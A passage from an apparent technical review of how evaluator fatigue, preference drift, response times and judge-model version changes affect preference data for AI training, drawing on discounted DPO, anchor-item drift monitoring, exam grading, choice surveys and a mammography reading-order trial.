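Ghafouri and colleagues' examples from PRISM, a data set of scored conversations, are better evidence of unstable judgment because they include cases where one person scored the same text more than once. One person gave the same routine chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points and judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real preference. They had selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

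### Who judged, when and for how long

To test for fatigue, researchers need to know who made each judgment, when, and how long that person had already been working. Public preference data sets rarely provide all of this.

MultiPref, which contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, is one of the more informative datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that four people judged each pair, and *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the data include how long the 227 evaluators spent on each judgment. These times can reveal hurried work. But someone who spends 40 seconds on a comparison may be in their first minute of work or their fifth hour, so researchers also need to know the order of the judgments or when each one was made.

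HelpSteer2, another widely used data set, has three to five judgments per pair but no evaluator identifiers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference data sets omit these identifiers, and instead treats the scores in the same position on each pair's list as if they came from one person. This improved training in its tests, but it can't show whether any real evaluator's judgments changed.

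The Chatbot Arena data include the time of each vote and a scrambled identifier based on the voter's network address. Researchers could use these to reconstruct individual voting sessions and compare early and late votes on the same pair of models. That would test fatigue more directly than Chen and colleagues' monthly trends, though several people can share an address, so a reconstructed session could mix their votes.

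Much less is public about the evaluators who work for AI companies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that data sets often include timestamps but usually lack records of breaks, workload and the material people saw earlier. Journalists have described low pay, high volumes of work and the use of outside vendors. They rarely report whether the same people both label disturbing content and compare chatbot answers, so outsiders can't check whether strain from one task affects the other.

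Teams can publish such details with little effort. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a paper on a collection of 3,000 labeled memes, reports that evaluators worked six to seven hours a day for three months. They labeled for 45 to 50 minutes at a time, took required breaks of 10 to 15 minutes, and stopped at about 40 to 50 memes a day. The team chose this daily limit after evaluators in a trial phase said their attention faded beyond it. Teams that collect preference data could report their schedules in the same way and add an anonymous evaluator identifier and a time to each judgment.

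## Giving less weight to old or uncertain preference labels

If a data set records when an evaluator made each judgment and how long it took, a training program can use both to weight the labels. An old label may reflect a preference the evaluator no longer holds, and a slow answer may mean that the evaluator could hardly choose. Both methods work reasonably well when evaluators are alert, but they can weight labels wrongly when evaluators are tired.

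### Labels that fade with age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted a common training method to favor recent labels. The original, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It calculates each answer's score from the language model itself:

score = λ × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability before training)

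Here λ is again the KL coefficient, and the score omits a constant that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. If λ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the score gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people will choose the preferred answer 80% of the time. Training adjusts the probabilities until such predictions fit the recorded choices.

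Ordinary DPO treats a choice from January like one from June. In Non-Stationary DPO, an answer's score can change over time, and the aim is to learn the latest scores. The program multiplies each label's contribution to the training error by

weight = γ^age

A label's age is the number of time steps between it and the newest labels, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a label 10 steps old has a weight of 0.60, and one 50 steps old about 0.08. With γ at 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

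The evaluators who switched from detailed to concise answers three-quarters of the way through a campaign chose the detailed answer in 69% of all comparisons. If the campaign has 100 steps and γ is 0.95, the detailed answer's weighted share falls to 33%, so training favors the concise answer. The correction is only partial, since the evaluators now pick the detailed answer just 12% of the time.

Discounting labels makes estimates less precise when preferences haven't changed. With these settings, the weighted labels estimate a preference about as precisely as 39 steps of equally weighted labels would. For a person who made 600 choices, this loses as much precision as discarding more than 360 of them.

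### What the proof assumes

Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one, judged by the preferences people hold at the end. The limit is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels. When preferences stay the same, standard methods need four times as many to halve their limit. If preferences change four times as much in total, the limit Son and colleagues prove doubles.

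The proof covers simple policies that score an answer by adding up weighted features. It also requires a steady supply of labels at every step and a starting model that produces varied enough answers. Preferences may change suddenly or gradually, but the team has to know an upper bound on the total change, because γ depends on it:

γ = 1 − √(bound on total change ÷ (number of features × number of steps))

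With 8 features, 100 steps and a bound of 2, γ is 0.95. A team running a real campaign would rarely know this bound in advance.

The proof does not model fatigue separately, so if random answers late in a campaign shrink the score gaps, the smaller gaps become the target.

### Simulated changes of mind

Son and colleagues tested the method on several data sets, each divided into 100 time steps. Accuracy here means how often the trained model's scores agreed with the choices made after the change.

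| Data | Simulated change | Result of discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial choices | Gradual, over the middle third | Above 80% accuracy for γ from 0.5 to 0.97; ordinary DPO did worse |
| Survey questions on global issues | Gradual, from US opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% |
| Chatbot answers | Sudden, from one reward model to another | Up to about 20 percentage points better |
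| Answers to risky requests | Gradual, from a helpfulness score to a safety score | More than 10 points better |
| Chatbot answers | None | About the same as ordinary DPO |

With sudden changes, the advantage of discounting was largest when most labels had flipped and the change came late. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the labels reflect the new preferences, but with γ at 0.95 those labels have about 65% of the total weight. When 70% or fewer of the labels differed between the two reward models, discounting made little difference. Adding the time step to the prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn the change didn't help much either.

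These results show that discounting old labels can track a change in preferences, but the tests were favorable to it. In the sudden version of the risky-request test, Son and colleagues set γ using the known date of the change, which a real team would have to guess. That γ reduced the weight of every label from before the change to about 1% or less.

The drift in these experiments also didn't come from people changing their minds. The survey experiments simulated it by blending real people's answers from two countries. The other labels came from formulas or reward models, which fatigue doesn't affect. The newest labels were therefore always the best guide to the test answers. A test of fatigue would make the last labels less reliable and then score the model on an alert evaluator's choices.

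### When the newest labels are the worst

Discounting is risky in long sessions because it gives the most weight to the labels an evaluator makes when they are most tired. The table compares three possibilities for the last 25 of 100 steps. The second column is the share of choices the named answer should win, and γ is 0.95.

| What happens in the last quarter | Correct share | Equal weights | Discounted |
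|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators change their minds about detailed answers | 12% | 69% | 33% |
| Fatigue makes 40% of choices random, which hurts the better answer | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| In half the comparisons, tired evaluators pick the longer answer unread, which hurts the shorter one | 60% | 53% | 38% |

Discounting helps in the first case and does harm in the other two. In the last case, weighting the labels equally still puts the shorter answer slightly ahead, as alert evaluators would, but discounting puts the longer one ahead.

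Measuring age in sessions instead of individual judgments can reduce the risk. Rest usually restores an evaluator's attention, but it doesn't bring back a preference they have abandoned. If all labels from a session have the same weight, those from the last hour, when the evaluator is tired, no longer count for more than those from the first. With γ at 0.8 per session, labels from five sessions ago would still fade to a weight of 0.33. This method doesn't help with boredom that builds up over weeks, and it reacts slowly if people change their criteria within a session, as the EvalGen developers did.

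Giving older labels less weight favors evaluators' newest preferences. Those aren't always the ones that should count, even when the evaluators are alert, so a team should make that choice deliberately.

### Windows, restarts and change detection

Discounting comes from research on bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. In a dueling bandit, the program tries two options at a time and learns only which one won, much like a program that shows an evaluator two candidates. Son and colleagues mention two other ways to handle change in bandit problems. A sliding window keeps only the most recent results, and a restart discards everything and begins again.

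Suppose again that preferences change after step 75 of 100. At step 100, a window of the last 25 steps contains only new preferences and gives the right answer. A 50-step window contains equal amounts of old and new, so they cancel out. A 10-step window is safe but discards more than half of the useful labels.

How well restarts work depends on when preferences happen to change. If the program restarts after every 40 steps and preferences change after step 75, then at step 79 it has 35 steps of old preferences and only four of new ones. At step 81, just after a restart, all its labels are up to date, but it has only one step of them to learn from.

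In their artificial test, Son and colleagues compared discounting older labels with using windows of several lengths. A window of 33 steps, which exactly matched the stable period at the end, eventually did about as well as discounting but needed more training. Longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, which helps when nobody knows when the preferences changed.

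A program could also discard old labels only when it detects a change in the evaluator's preferences. This avoids losing good data while preferences are stable, but a drop in the accuracy of the program's predictions is not enough to show that preferences have changed, because fatigue also lowers accuracy. If the evaluator is only tired, discarding the old labels would remove the careful ones and keep the careless ones.

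The direction of the errors can help distinguish a new preference from fatigue. Suppose the old labels predict that an evaluator will choose the detailed answer in about 18 of the next 20 comparisons. If the evaluator now prefers concise answers just as strongly, they will choose the detailed one only about two times. If they are guessing, they will choose it about ten times. A result near ten therefore suggests the evaluator may be tired, and a break should come before deleting any labels. A result near two is better evidence of a new preference, but it could also come from a habit of picking the shorter text, so some of the comparisons should be repeated after a rest.

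### Slow answers as a sign of close choices

Labels of the same age can also differ in how strong a preference they express. Someone who immediately picks one answer probably likes it much better, while someone who hesitates may find the two almost equally good. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) used this idea to learn scores from both choices and response times.

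They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It pictures a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for one option pushes the total up and evidence for the other pushes it down, until it reaches an upper or lower threshold and the person chooses. A larger score gap moves the total faster. With a gap of g and a threshold of c, the model gives

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2cg))

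average time = c × tanh(cg) ÷ g

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with consistency parameter β = 2c, so a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence, makes more consistent choices.

Response times are most useful when evaluators almost always choose the same option. With c at 1, increasing the gap from 2 to 3 raises the share choosing the better option only from 98% to 99.8%, a difference that would take many labels to detect. But the average response time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33 in the model's units. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when scores are a weighted sum of features, the program's error grows exponentially with the size of the scores if it learns from choices alone, and much more slowly if it also uses response times.

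Their method first roughly estimates the scores and the average time for each pair, then uses both to estimate the scores more accurately. In a simpler method, any error in the estimated time would carry over to the scores. If that time is 10% too long, the score gap comes out 9% too small. Their method multiplies the two first-stage errors together, so a 10% error in the time and a 20% error in the rough score leave an error of about 2%.

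In their experiments, this worked better than learning from choices alone, including on a data set of AI-generated images. But they simulated all the response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. The experiments show that the method can recover scores if people behave like the model, but they don't test whether people do.

### When evaluators disagree

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, used response times to find the average preference of anonymous people who want different things. Suppose 30% of evaluators prefer answer A by 3 points and 70% prefer answer B by half a point. A is ahead by 0.55 points on average, but with c at 1 it wins only 49% of the choices, so a model trained on choices alone slightly favors B. Response times show the difference in strength, because A's supporters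 take about a third as long to decide as B's.

Echenique and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method finds the true average preference even if each person answers only once. They also tested it on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. They estimated how much the group cared about money relative to waiting, then compared this estimate with the average of the preferences fitted to each individual. With 5,000 decisions, the estimate's direction was within about 4 degrees of that average, compared with about 6.5 degrees using choices alone.

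That is a modest improvement, and the task involved little reading. Comparing two long chatbot answers also takes reading time, which a strong preference doesn't reduce.

### Real annotation times gave no benefit

*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption, that a person's faster answers tend to express stronger preferences than their slower ones on similar tasks. The program groups comparisons by evaluator and text length, ranks each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give the faster comparisons larger score gaps. The program never compares different evaluators' times, so it doesn't matter if one is twice as slow as another.

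With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the ordinary Bradley-Terry method to do equally well. Real response times from MultiPref gave disappointing results. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| What the program used to rank preferences by strength | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
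| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Evaluators' own ratings of strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four evaluators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. One likely reason is that MultiPref's evaluators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision.

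Agreement among evaluators was a better guide. Using it, the program matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring agreement took four judgments per pair. A team that would otherwise collect one judgment per pair would therefore need almost three times as many judgments in total.

### When a tired evaluator speeds up or slows down

Fatigue could shorten or lengthen response times. Some people settle for less evidence to finish sooner, which lowers the threshold c. Others take in what they read more slowly, which has the same effect as a smaller score gap. The table shows what the drift-diffusion model predicts. The last two columns show the gap a program would infer if it assumed c was always 1.

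| Evaluator and pair | Picks the better answer | Average time | Gap inferred from choices | Gap inferred from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, gap of 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Alert, gap of 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tired and hasty (c = 0.5), gap of 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Tired and slow (evidence at half speed), gap of 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choices alone can't distinguish the last three rows, which is the familiar problem of separating β from the score gap. Response times solve part of it. The hasty evaluator answers four times as fast as an alert one who is equally unsure, so a sudden increase in speed with less consistent choices suggests carelessness. But a slow, tired evaluator still can't be distinguished from an alert one judging a harder pair.

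When a tired evaluator speeds up, faster answers no longer indicate stronger preferences. The program still treats the quick answers as signs of a strong preference and estimates a gap of 2, twice the true one. Sawarni and colleagues' correction doesn't prevent this, because it deals with errors in estimating the average time, not with a change in the evaluator's caution. If the program also discounts old labels, it gives the hasty answers extra weight both for being recent and for being fast.

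Slowing down does less harm. The program infers a smaller gap and so understates the preference, but it doesn't give extra weight to a tired person's answers.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the threshold from the data instead of fixing it in advance, but they assume it is the same for everyone. They acknowledge that caution may vary between people or over time, and show that when thresholds differ, the estimate moves toward the lowest one as the amount of data grows. A minority of hasty answers could therefore determine the threshold applied to everyone. If the estimate fell from 1 to 0.5, their formula would give a careful answer of average speed less than a thousandth of its proper weight.

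They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group when the reason for the difference is known. For long sessions, the groups could be the first and last hour of each evaluator's work. *ResponseRank* could do the same by ranking early and late answers separately. Otherwise, an evaluator who speeds up from 30 seconds per comparison in the morning to 12 in the afternoon would appear to have much stronger preferences later in the day. The speed-up might also come from practice and be harmless, as in the Setswana campaign, where faster work didn't predict disagreement.

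The money decisions could be a first test, since each person made about 140 of them. If people became faster and less consistent on equally close choices toward the end, a falling threshold would be a good explanation. If they became faster but stayed just as consistent, they had probably got used to the task, and their late answers would deserve as much weight as their early ones.

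## Fixed anchor items that show when the judge has changed

A language model doesn't tire and give hasty late answers as a human evaluator might, but its scoring can still change. The company that runs the model can replace it with a new version, or someone can edit the scoring prompt, and the same outputs then get different scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared different sizes of one model and successive releases of another on four data sets. Only one upgrade, from the smallest size to the next, made the judge reliably more accurate.

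Scores can change substantially when a judge model is updated. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score, three toward strictness and two toward leniency. The largest shift was a 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A school that made that switch between terms would have seen scores fall sharply even if its students wrote just as well.

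### Old answers as a reference

Suppose a team uses a language model to score a chatbot's answers, and the average score falls. Either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses anchor items to tell which. The team sets aside, for example, 200 old answers with human labels. After every fifth new answer, the current judge also scores a randomly chosen anchor. Changes to the chatbot can't affect the old answers, so if the judge's scores for them shift, the judge has changed.

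With all scores between 0 and 1, Li calculates

rescaled gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) ÷ 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human label agree, and a higher value means the judge is more lenient. Li first has the judge score the whole anchor set and uses the average gap as a baseline, so the judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start.

### A running product of bets

One anchor reveals little, because a judge's scores differ from human labels in both directions. The program therefore accumulates evidence as if it were betting that the judge has become more lenient. The evidence starts at 1, and each anchor changes it:

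new evidence = old evidence × (1 + bet size × (gap − baseline))

A second product, with the gap and the baseline swapped, tests whether the judge has become stricter. The program sets each bet size using only earlier anchors, and caps it so the evidence can't become negative.

If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so every bet is fair. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one in 40 chance of ever reaching $40, however long they play. The same limit applies to the evidence. The alarm goes off when either product reaches

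threshold = 2 × number of criteria ÷ accepted false-alarm rate

The 2 allows for the two directions. With one criterion and an accepted rate of 5%, the threshold is 40.

Suppose the gap moves from a baseline of 0.5 to a steady 0.6, meaning the judge now scores everything 0.2 higher. With a bet size of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.1. The evidence reaches 37.4 after 38 anchors and 41.1 after 39, which sets off the alarm. At one anchor for every five new answers, this takes 195 answers. Real gaps vary, which slows the process. If the gap alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, the average is still 0.6, but the alarm takes 45 to 48 anchors.

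Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because the team can check the evidence after every anchor and stop whenever it likes without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. An ordinary test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the team checks the evidence once. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Blaming the judge or the system

A similar set of running products monitors the new answers and raises a system alarm if quality drops by more than a small margin on any criterion and topic. A stricter judge can set off this alarm too, so Li combines the two:

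- **The judge changed** if the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm, comes no more than a set number of answers after it, or is the only alarm. This waiting period is the guard window.
- **The system got worse** if the system alarm goes off and the guard window ends without an anchor alarm.
- **No change** if neither alarm goes off.

If both the judge and the system have changed, the verdict is usually "judge," because the scores for the new answers are no longer trustworthy. This verdict doesn't rule out a problem with the system, so the team still has to recalibrate the judge and then check the system again.

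The rule works only if the anchors show that the judge has changed before the guard window ends. In one test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a guard window of 50 answers. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every 5 answers, the rule never attributed the lower scores to the system in 120 runs. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 answers, it wrongly did so in 98 of 120.

### Results with two real changes

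Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items drawn from HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. The judge changed after the 300th item. In one test, a newer and slightly more lenient model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other, the same model got a new prompt telling it to choose the lower score when torn between two. The system also got worse in half of the runs with the stricter prompt. Those runs used a guard window of 300 items.

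| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarm about an unchanged judge | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The paper's summary reports a perfect result of 240 out of 240, but its detailed table lists only two groups of 60 runs. The figure of 60 out of 60 is also slightly too high. Li's comparison with other detectors gives 97%, probably because two of the alarms came before the judge had changed.

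The stricter prompt is the better test of attribution because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge was very unlikely to set it off.

Li compared the method with two older ones on the same anchors. A rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, checks whether the average of the most recent gaps differs significantly from the baseline. Li repeated it after every anchor, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of the unchanged streams of summaries. The comparison doesn't include a version with a stricter threshold, which would have raised fewer false alarms.

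The Page-Hinkley test adds up departures from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total has moved far enough in one direction. Li set its threshold using 60 other streams in which nothing changed, so it rarely gave false alarms. But it detected the more lenient version in only 8% of runs with chatbot answers and 40% with summaries, compared with 65% and 100% for the stricter prompt.

The betting method's advantage depends on having many anchors. With chatbot answers, it detected the lenient version in only 7% of runs when it used 50 anchors and re-scored one after every twentieth answer. Even with the full anchor schedule, the typical delay was 498 answers, or about 100 anchor scores.

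### Changes that the average gap can miss

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three models as judges of research proposals. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. A new version of Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so its average score hardly changed. Li's method tracks the average gap, so it could miss a change like Gemma's.

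Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 scores before a team adopts a new version of the judge. If more than half of the scores are identical, the team shouldn't use that version. If the ranking has changed more than it does when the same version scores twice, the team should rescore the old items. If only the average has moved, an adjustment is enough. The size of the measured shift also depends on the anchors. Gemma's average shift was almost three times as large on specially chosen anchors as on the wider pool of proposals.

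When a team knows the date of a version change, it can compare the two versions on the same items. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. This takes much less work than continuous monitoring, but a team that repeated the comparison every week in case of an unannounced change would get false alarms, as the rolling z-test did.

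### Pre-scored scripts in exam grading

Exam programs already use anchors to monitor graders. Senior examiners mark some students' answers in advance, and the program mixes these into each grader's work without identifying them. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, these answers typically make up about 5% of a grader's work. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that the program may retrain or dismiss graders whose marks differ too often from the senior examiners', or have their work rescored.

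*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) gives figures from a US English test taken by about 1.7 million students. The test's 1,329 graders gave 644,670 scores, about 485 each, to 15,087 short answers that experts had already scored. The analysis excluded full essays. On a scale from 0 to 2, the graders' scores differed from the experts' by about 0.16 points on average. The average error didn't change noticeably over days of grading, though individual graders varied considerably from day to day.

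This is good evidence that a monitored workforce can stay accurate for weeks. It is weaker evidence about fatigue within a session, because the analysis counted days rather than hours. Supervisors also used the monitoring results to correct graders, which may have prevented some drift. Evening graders' errors were about 0.012 points larger than day graders' errors, but people could choose their shifts, so tiredness is only one possible explanation. The study measured the size of errors but not their direction, so a group that went from slightly too strict to slightly too lenient could have looked stable.

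Studies have found some change in graders' severity over time. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay graders drifted toward the group average over five periods. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay graders became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others over several years. The total effect was less than one point on score scales spanning more than 400 points.

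In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) distributed benchmark essays during live grading and recorded when graders started and finished each packet, so that they could track severity and accuracy separately. They also looked for changes in how graders used individual score levels, which could reveal a problem like Mistral's.

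To compare results between years, graders rescore a sample of old answers. In the main US national assessment, agreement between old and new scores should be within 8 percentage points of the earlier level for simple questions and within 10 for complex ones, according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency. A consistent shift can pass this check. If agreement falls from 90% to 83% because graders have become one point stricter on 7% of the answers, the question is still within the limit, though its average score has dropped by 0.07 points.

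The choice of old answers can also create a false impression of drift. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that a standard test can make graders appear stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending on which answers the program selects. Suppose an answer can get 1 or 2 points, and graders as strict as the original ones would change a fifth of the 1s and a fifth of the 2s on a second reading. If the sample contains 50 1s and 50 2s, about 10 scores go up and 10 go down. If it contains 10 1s and 90 2s, about 2 go up and 18 go down, so the graders appear to have become stricter.

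The remedy is to compare the new scores with second scores from the original year, separately for answers that first received a 1 and those that first received a 2. Li's baseline, which shows how the original judge scored the same anchors, serves the same purpose. A team that used only its best outputs as anchors and measured no baseline could mistake ordinary disagreement for a stricter judge.

### Anchors for people who guide an optimizer

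Li tested only language models, so it is uncertain how well the betting method would work with people. One difficulty is that people can remember anchors they have already judged. Li's schedule makes 240 random draws from 200 anchors, so on average a person would see about 140 different anchors and 100 repeats. Someone who recognized an anchor might repeat their old answer or judge it with unusual care. Exam markers can also see repeated items. *Quality of marking*, a guide for exam boards in England, gives instructions for reporting cases in which someone has marked the same pre-scored item more than once.

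Unlike hidden repeats, anchors with reference labels can work even if each evaluator sees each one only once. But then the evaluator can't judge the whole set beforehand, so the baseline has to be estimated. If the anchors' gaps typically vary by 0.15 around the average, 50 early anchors give a baseline with a margin of error of about 0.04. The more lenient model in Li's tests shifted the gap by less than this margin. An inaccurate baseline also undermines the guarantee about false alarms, because the program can treat the error as a small, permanent change and keep accumulating evidence.

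Anchors also use up judgments that could guide the optimizer. Suppose a tired evaluator answers some items at random, and their agreement with the reference labels falls from 90% to 74%. A program that bet only on falling agreement, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and the best possible bet size, would need roughly 30 to 40 anchors to detect the drop. If anchors made up 5% of all judgments, this would take 600 to 800 judgments, while the students in Miyazaki and colleagues' study made only 600 each.

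Exam programs can do this because each grader scores thousands of answers. A smaller project could combine the anchor results of several evaluators, which would reveal a shared change sooner but could hide one person's fatigue. It could also put more anchors near the end of each session, when fatigue is most likely, and compare the results with those from equally difficult anchors at the beginning.

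When evaluators give scores, the program should track the size of each gap on anchor items as well as its direction. If a careless evaluator scores some outputs too high and others too low, the errors can cancel out and leave the average gap unchanged. Comparisons don't have this problem because mistakes in either direction lower agreement.

The reference labels can also become outdated. The developers testing EvalGen loosened a rule so that only most of the names in an answer had to be proper nouns. Anchors labeled under the old rule would have flagged anyone who followed the new one. Li recommends relabeling the anchors periodically. The evaluators being monitored shouldn't relabel them alone, because a habit they had picked up could then become part of the reference. Even expert labels may reflect one person's opinion. According to *Which is better*, a senior examiner sometimes sets the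 official marks for pre-scored scripts alone.

The anchors also have to change as the outputs change, because pairs from the start of training may be too easy to reveal fatigue. A team could add a few anchors at every stage and have several rested people label them, while keeping some old ones so that judgments can still be compared with the original standard.

In much of interactive evolution, the only standard for checking a person's choices is what they chose earlier. Someone who began by breeding sporty cars and now prefers roomy ones would fail every anchor based on the old preference, even while judging well. When the program flags these failures, it could show them a few of the old pairs and ask whether they still agree with their choices.

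## Long judgment sessions tested in surveys, screening and clinics

Anchor items can show that an evaluator's judgment has changed, but only after the fact. To plan a session, a team also needs to know how long people can judge before their answers get worse. AI training offers little evidence on this, but survey researchers and doctors have much more, including a trial with more than a million women.

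### Noisier answers or changed preferences?

Transport planners often ask people to choose between imaginary trips, such as a quick drive on a toll road and a slow one on a free road. They repeat the question with different times and prices, then analyze the choices with the same kind of model that preference training uses. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) tests for fatigue by letting the consistency of the answers vary with the question's place in the survey. Its scale parameter, α, plays the same role as β in B-Pref, but has a separate value for each question. The value is set at 1 for the first question, so 0.8 for the tenth would mean noisier answers and 1.2 would mean more consistent ones.

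Choices alone normally don't show whether an evaluator is more consistent or the options' scores are further apart. These surveys largely avoid the problem by giving each person the questions in a random order. The tenth question is then as hard as the first on average, so harder questions can't explain a change in α.

A change in preferences shows up differently. Suppose each extra minute initially lowers a trip's score by 0.10 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.50.

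| Stage | Effect of a minute | Effect of a dollar | Minutes worth a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | −0.10 | −0.50 | 5 |
| Later, with noisier answers | −0.05 | −0.25 | 5 |
| Later, with more concern about money | −0.10 | −1.00 | 10 |

Noise shrinks the effects of money and time in proportion, so a dollar is still worth five minutes, while a new preference changes that ratio. The test needs options with measurable features, so it works for trips but not for melodies. It also pools everyone's answers to a given question, so learning in some people can mask fatigue in others.

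### Practice and the odd first question

Hess and colleagues applied the test to nine samples from five surveys in four countries. The samples included 7,159 people, most of whom made between 8 and 16 choices. Consistency did not decline steadily in any sample. In one group of 1,110 people from Atlanta, α rose from 1 to 1.23 over eight questions, probably because people had got used to the task. At a score gap of 1, that increase raises the share choosing the better option from 73% to 77%.

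In a Danish sample, α dropped to 0.35 at the second question and was 0.61 at the eighth. Fatigue can't explain the initial drop, because people had answered only one question. Many had picked the left-hand option in that question, which made their answers easy to predict, but they soon did this less often. Default answers can therefore be a sign of inexperience as well as tiredness.

In eight of the nine samples, the weights people gave to time, money and other features varied more between questions than noise alone could explain. Most of this variation had no clear direction. In the Atlanta group, though, people paid more attention to time and tolls as they went on, which may mean they were working out what they wanted. Correcting for changes in consistency barely changed the estimated trade-offs. In the Atlanta group, for example, the value of an hour's travel went from $8.12 to $8.09.

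Much of the worry about fatigue in this field goes back to a 1994 paper by Bradley and Daly, in which answers became significantly noisier over as many as sixteen choices. Each person in that survey saw the same nine options in different pairs until the answers gave a full ranking. Hess and colleagues suspect that the repetition bored respondents. The repetition also makes the older survey a closer match for a knockout tournament in interactive evolution, where evaluators see the winners repeatedly, so its result is still relevant here.

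Answer quality has also declined little in longer surveys where each pair is new. In six online experiments in 2015, 6,534 people each chose between two imaginary presidential candidates 30 times. The candidates differed in 4 to 20 features, always including education and party. The table shows how strongly these two features affected the choices of the 4,921 people in the first five experiments.

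| Question | Effect of education, in percentage points | Effect of party, in percentage points | Variation in choices that the two explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 26.3 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 7.9% |
| 30 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 7.5% |

Nearly all of the decline came between the first and second questions, too early for fatigue to explain it. The effects of other features, such as age and policy positions, also persisted, so people weren't relying only on party. The sixth experiment, with people from a different survey panel, gave similar results.

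These were mostly practiced survey takers judging a familiar subject, and 30 choices is not many. Miyazaki and colleagues' students made that many in each of twenty generations. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) reports some fatigue but limited practical effects in three studies with 32 choices each. Hess and colleagues also mention an experiment with 96 choices, where answers became more consistent at first, then less so.

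### A million mammograms in two orders

In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They usually work through a batch in the same order. In laboratory experiments, people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time passes. If the same happens in screening, both specialists are least alert for the same women, those at the end of the batch.

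Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy, having one of the readers work backward. Suppose each reader finds 90% of cancers in the first half of their work and 70% in the second, and the two miss cancers independently. If they use the same order, both miss 1% of cancers in the first half of the batch and 9% in the second, or 5% on average. If they use opposite orders, one of them is always fresh and both miss only 3%. They should also disagree more often, and their colleagues settle those cases.

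The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centers and included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. For each of 37,688 batches, typically of about 35 women, a computer randomly assigned the two readers to work in the same order or in opposite orders. In some of the same-order batches, both readers worked backward, so a reader couldn't guess the batch's group from the direction.

| Outcome | Same order | Opposite orders |
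|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer found | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women the readers disagreed about | 3.48% | 3.43% |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |

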